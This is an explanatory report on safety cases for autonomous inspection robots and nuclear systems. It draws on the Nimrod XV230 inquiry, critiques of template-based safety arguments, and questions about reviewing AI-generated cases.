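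The only manual step is entering the requirements, but meaning can be lost there. For example, a robot that looks for dangerous gas is required to record the location of an obstacle within one time unit. The template version requires it to read the odometer within that time. An odometer measures distance travelled, which doesn't give a location unless the robot also knows its route. FDR could therefore prove the formula true even if the robot failed the original requirement. Someone who knows the robot needs to compare each original requirement with its template version before anyone relies on the result.

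### Arguments for a type of mission

Many inspection robots do similar tasks, so parts of their safety arguments could be similar too. *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots* (2025), by the same four researchers as the continuous-assurance paper, proposes argument patterns based on standard missions. These include strict-order patrol, in which a robot visits places in a fixed sequence, and global avoidance, in which it never enters certain places. The nuclear patrol combines the two. Developers would support the argument with formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and compare the results.

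The first application is a robot that inspects road verges, which the researchers describe as work in progress. An avoidance pattern might contain the claim "[robot] never enters [area]". The area could be the carriageway for the verge robot and a radiation hot spot for the nuclear robot. The claim has the same form for both, but the verge robot has to detect the edge of the road, whereas the nuclear robot needs a reliable radiation map. The hazards of failure also differ, because a robot that stops in a traffic lane immediately endangers drivers.

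In September 2024 regulators and safety bodies discussed this range of uses at a workshop held by CRADLE, the Manchester research centre that also supported the continuous-assurance paper. Speakers came from ONR, the Health and Safety Executive, the Environment Agency, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the Rail Safety and Standards Board. Smaller groups then considered inspection robots for ground, nuclear, underwater and aerial work. A common pattern for all four would have to leave the safe response blank, because a ground robot can often stop where it is, while a drone needs somewhere to land and an underwater robot may lose contact with its operator.

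### What nuclear inspection still lacks

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a research workshop, compares 11 case studies of autonomous systems. One is a Scout Mini robot that takes photographs during routine inspections of a nuclear facility. Its proposed safety system runs alongside the control system and must be physically separate from it, which is a stronger requirement than a separate safety module in the software.

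For this case, the report lists program model checking, monitoring during operation and simulation as verification methods. Under assurance evidence it lists runtime monitoring, redundancy, segregation and predictable behaviour, but most of these are design features or claims rather than evidence. A second sensor, for instance, is evidence of safety only if tests or analysis show that it still works when the first one fails. The same table gives the open problem as "Demonstrating acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings", which is the main thing a safety case has to do.

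The workshop's participants want future case studies to make clear which questions they can and can't answer. A case study of a robot arm for catching space debris shows why physical tests matter. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. The physical tests exposed hardware limits that affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The nuclear entry lists no physical experiments. Benjumea and colleagues' laboratory tests partly fill this gap but covered only one safety rule.

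## The Nimrod aircraft and the objections to template safety cases

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a crewed aircraft with no machine learning, the RAF's Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, and its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), became the standard account of how a safety case can go wrong. In its older safety case guide, ONR told nuclear inspectors to read the review and to check that licensees had learned from it.

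Fuel most likely overflowed from a tank during the refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through joints. It then reached a compartment called a dry bay, where it touched a duct carrying very hot air. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, it is at least as likely as not that no part failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. The danger came from their positions, which resulted from design decisions in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. A study limited to part failures would have missed it. For this reason, SACE looks for harm that can occur without any part failing.

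### How the Nimrod case was compiled

The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes three phases of work on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two. A Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

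BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hazard that later destroyed XV230, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports.

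The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the duct fire "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised.

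*MASSC Issue 3* lists several statements in the case that were wrong:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual situation |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts |
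| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked at a rate of 30 a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The last estimate was wrong by a very large factor. If it applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and maintenance staff knew about the leaks. But nobody at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Full access to it was possible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

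The review traces these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But engineers did not fit the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, so the earlier years provided no information about the hazard it created. The same problem arises when a licensee relies on a robot's record from before a major modification.

The review concludes that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, since someone who inspected the bay could have discovered that it had no fire suppression. But finding the hazard would have helped only if the MOD had then paid for a change or restricted refuelling.

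### Why Haddon-Cave wanted short, home-grown cases

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explained the lessons of Nimrod to a nuclear industry conference. One of his twelve criticisms of military safety cases was that they were too long. Some of the length served to justify consultants' invoices, and the important hazards were hard to find among minor ones that received equal attention. Another was that outside consultants wrote the cases, sometimes without ever having seen the type of aircraft.

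He recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but bring them in-house, shorten them and give operators and maintenance staff a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard evidence for involving employees. A report that Lord Cullen had commissioned suggested that employees who helped produce a case would feel it was theirs and could be more committed to its arguments. Senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable employees' contributions were.

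However, writing a safety case in-house does not guarantee good judgment. The MOD's own team gave the fatal hazard its final rating. People who work with a machine know how they use it, but they may also be used to its faults. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's history of fuel leaks a "normalization of deviance", meaning that people had come to accept an abnormal condition as normal. An in-house case therefore still needs critical review by someone outside the organization.

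### Filling in the form

Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases followed the same mechanical format, and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. A published template makes it easier to produce cases this way because it provides the format. He did not blame a template for the Nimrod safety case, however, so the accident is only indirectly relevant to templates.

Tim Kelly, who developed GSN at the University of York, had warned about this in 2008. One of the seven "traps" he described is the routine safety case, whose writers force each problem into a structure that a regulator has accepted before. Kelly thought an industry should worry when all its safety cases start to look alike. *MASSC Issue 3* repeats the warning and labels its own example diagram "not intended as a template".

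The SMIRK case contains a mild example of the problem. Its team took the 93 per cent limit for correct detections from the AMLAS guidance, where the number was only an illustration. The pond-boat case has a blank where the safety margin should be. A reviewer can see that the blank needs work but may not notice that a plausible number was copied from an example. Template writers could reduce this risk by leaving such numbers out, though the guidance would then be harder to understand.

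### Looking for evidence of safety

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) groups her objections under three headings. The first is confirmation bias. People who start with the conclusion that a system is safe look for support and tend to ignore contrary information. The second is that developers often write the case after finishing the design, when a serious problem would be expensive to fix and they are under more pressure to show that the system is safe. The third is that the work becomes a paperwork exercise.

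Writing a safety argument from the top down may contribute to the bias. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, point out that authors usually start with the main claim, although the logic runs from the evidence up. An author who has already written "the robot detects every obstacle" will search for test results that support it. Someone who started from the test results might write a weaker claim, such as "the robot detected 96 per cent of obstacles in clear water". A template strengthens the effect because somebody else has written the favourable claim before anyone has tested the robot.

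ONR had encountered similar problems in nuclear safety cases. Its older guide describes a "good news culture", in which expert judgment nearly always supports the claim and authors play down areas of doubt. It also describes cases where an early section assumes, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later sections treat this as fact.

One remedy, proposed by Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, is to change the main claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled" and to state where more work is needed. This wording at least lets a safety case include bad news. But the MOD team's judgement of "tolerable" was already about risk, and it was wrong.

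### Losing sight of the particular site

A general claim can also hide facts about a particular system. Another of Kelly's traps is a diagram that contains the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as support. In the Nimrod's case, 40 per cent of the hazards in BAE Systems' reports were still open, but such a diagram would have looked the same if all of them had been closed.

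Templates for robots contain many claims of this kind. The claim "[Robot] stops before it reaches [obstacle]" could apply to a boat in a clean test tank or in a pond full of sludge. The details that matter most for safety go into the blanks, or into context notes that a hurried reader may skip.

A template can also remind the author to supply these details. *MASSC Issue 3* recommends defining exactly which aircraft the claim covers, what it will do and where, since aircraft of the same type may carry different equipment. This makes it easier to recognise a new use that the argument does not cover. But a prompt only ensures that the author gives an answer, which may be wrong. The Nimrod case contained an answer about fire protection in the dry bay, and an inspection of the aircraft would have shown that it was false.

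### The defenders' replies

Defenders of safety cases accept most of these criticisms. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. Defenders and critics disagree about whether the faults come from bad practice or from the method itself, in which the organisation seeking approval argues that its own system is safe.

Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS and SACE and so has a stake in the answer, thinks the existing notations are adequate and the process needs to change. In the proposed method, authors write one level of the argument, look for reasons to doubt it, decide how to deal with each one, and make the necessary changes to the argument or the system before they write the next level. An independent review follows, and the operator keeps the case up to date.

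The example is an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first level divides it into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. To take an invented example, a reviewer might ask at this point about electric shocks. If the hazard log does not mention them, the team can add them while the pump is still being designed. Hawkins stresses that the main claim should be tested rather than assumed.

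Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument that authors often mix. The risk argument covers only things that could directly cause or prevent a hazard. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the risk argument, such as the skill of the analysts. Operational arguments cover what users must do. If the Nimrod safety case had included the claim about when the duct was in use in an operational argument given to the crews, somebody would probably have objected.

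This is a good answer to the complaint that developers write safety cases too late. It is less convincing as an answer to confirmation bias, because it depends on people's willingness to challenge the argument, and the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser. Defeaters, as used in the Adelard templates, have the same limitation, since an author can record several easy doubts and leave out the serious one.

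### A template used as a standard

Some researchers would give templates more authority. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2016 book chapter by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada and the University of Toulouse, proposes that an industry agree on a complete template for each type of product and use it as the standard. They object that most current software standards mainly regulate how developers work. A good process makes a good product more likely, but it does not show that a particular product is safe.

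Their template would exist before the product does. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, it would specify the evidence required and the acceptance criteria it must meet. This addresses confirmation bias because a developer could not quietly choose an easier test after seeing the results. SMIRK's team compared one result with a limit of 3 per cent, although the written requirement allowed only 1 per cent. Under an agreed standard, they would have had to declare this deviation.

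Products of the same type still differ, so the template has optional branches. Wassyng and colleagues use insulin pumps as examples:

| Kind of branch | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark | Includes the branch only if the pump has a light |
| Exactly one | Pumps use different connectors for the tube | Chooses the branch for that connector |
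| At least one | A user may type in glucose readings, or a meter may send them | Includes one branch or both |

If a product has a feature that the template does not cover, the developer adds a branch and marks it as new. Reviewers can then concentrate on the new branches, which partly answers the objection that templates hide what is unique to a product.

Wassyng and colleagues list four problems in constructing such templates. Users may treat the templates as checklists. Every template will have omissions, and users have no established way to recognise a gap that its writers didn't foresee. Existing standards may contain essential material that doesn't fit into an argument. The last problem, which Wassyng and colleagues consider much more serious, is that the approach does not yet work for systems assembled from other systems.

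The last problem is common on nuclear sites. A licensee might put a commercial robot arm, another company's vision software and a new controller into an old glovebox with its own ventilation. Nuclear robots also vary much more than insulin pumps. Even for pumps, the results were preliminary and did not prove that one template could cover a whole type of product.

Wassyng and colleagues also disagree with Hawkins's choice to divide the main claim by hazard. They would first ask whether the requirements are right, whether the system meets them, whether it will stay safe as it changes, and whether people will operate it as assumed. They put the hazard analysis lower in the argument because nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and because they think building a case around the hazards already dealt with encourages confirmation bias.

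Their structure would need less revision when the product changed, because the top level would stay the same for every pump. But it would put the product's worst dangers lower in the argument, and Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that failed to highlight the main hazards. A short summary of the main hazards before the argument would reduce this problem.

### An assessor's own argument

Gao and colleagues, who would also like to see such templates in the nuclear industry, propose that an assessor build a separate safety argument and use it to examine the applicant's. Their example is the protection system of the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. This system must shut down, or "trip", the reactor when necessary.

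An applicant would probably argue that the requirements are right and that the equipment meets them. The assessor's main claim, which is much narrower, is that no credible failure in the systems that feed signals to the protection system will cause a missed trip because of the protection system's design. Supporting this claim takes information from several branches of the applicant's argument, so it tests whether those branches fit together.

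The assessor then divides failures into three groups: single random failures, such as a stuck valve; systematic failures that affect several parts at once, such as those caused by an earthquake or a software error; and everything else. The applicant must have identified each random failure, worked out how bad it could be and dealt with it. Gao and colleagues use the Fukushima accident to show why working out how bad a failure could be needs its own claim. The plant's designers had identified tsunamis as a hazard and relied on a seawall, but underestimated how high the water could rise.

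The paper does not specify when the assessor should write this argument. Writing it before reading the submission would make sense, because the applicant's structure could otherwise influence the assessor's questions. For the Nimrod, an assessor might have started with the claim "fuel cannot reach a hot surface anywhere in the aircraft". Checking it would have meant tracing fuel and hot air through each compartment, whatever headings BAE Systems had used. For a robotic glovebox, the claim might be "no error by the vision system can break the containment".

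Gao and colleagues think several small arguments, each about one concern, may work as well as a single large one. That would also limit the cost. Their example covers only part of one safety function, and they developed it with advice from one expert assessor. It shows what such an argument looks like, but not how many faults it would help assessors find.

### How little has been tested

Most of this debate also rests on limited evidence. Haddon-Cave investigated one failure thoroughly, but had no comparable project with a better kind of safety case to compare it with. Wassyng and colleagues could report only an impression of industrial practice, because companies keep most of their safety cases confidential. Gao and colleagues say that the choice between building arguments from the top down and from the bottom up is still being researched.

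In a controlled experiment, researchers would give every team the same system with a hidden hazard, but give only some teams a template. If half of the teams without a template missed the hazard, compared with a third of those with one, the researchers would need more than 130 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to test hazards that the template doesn't mention, because a template would help people remember the hazards it lists but might make them less likely to look for others.

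Language models make this question more pressing because they can fill in a template much faster than a team of engineers. Members of the Clarissa project, whose tools assemble cases from templates, have warned that speed could do harm if reviewers become less able to challenge the result. Suppose a model completes a case with 500 claims, about as many as Aurora's, and gets ten of them (2 per cent) wrong. A reviewer who checked 50 claims at random would find one false claim on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

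Random checks are therefore not enough for the most important claims. A false statement that a compartment has fire suppression reads as smoothly as a true one, so somebody has to check it against the machine itself. ONR's draft principles already make the owner of the case responsible for anything AI contributes to it.

### Simpler cases and more evidence about AI

In 2025 the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that nuclear safety cases had grown in volume and complexity. ONR's older guide describes some of the causes. Authors copy large amounts of detail into the main document instead of referring to it, so users can't find the important claims. On large projects, reviewers approve many documents one at a time, and everyone assumes that the whole case is sound once the last one is signed.

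AI tends to make safety cases longer. SMIRK's team needed 34 items of evidence for one component in a simulator, and the glovebox team expected an AI safety case to roughly double the assurance work. NCC Group wants complete revalidation whenever the training data changes. A regulator that asked for all this and a shorter case might seem to contradict itself.

Keeping the evidence out of the main document resolves part of the conflict. Lord Cullen thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and where to find the details. The test results for a classifier could fill an archive while the argument about them took up a few pages. Separating them makes the case easier to use, but it does not reduce the work of producing or checking the evidence.

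Designers can reduce that work by making safety depend less on the AI, for example with a glovebox strong enough to withstand anything the arm might do. This is also the better design under ALARP if its cost is reasonable. It is not possible for a system that inspects welds, because the system's whole purpose is to judge images correctly. Such a system needs a lot of evidence, and wanting a simpler safety case is a poor reason to accept less. The licensee can still list the open hazards and the untested claims about the AI on the first pages, so that whoever signs the case has to read them.
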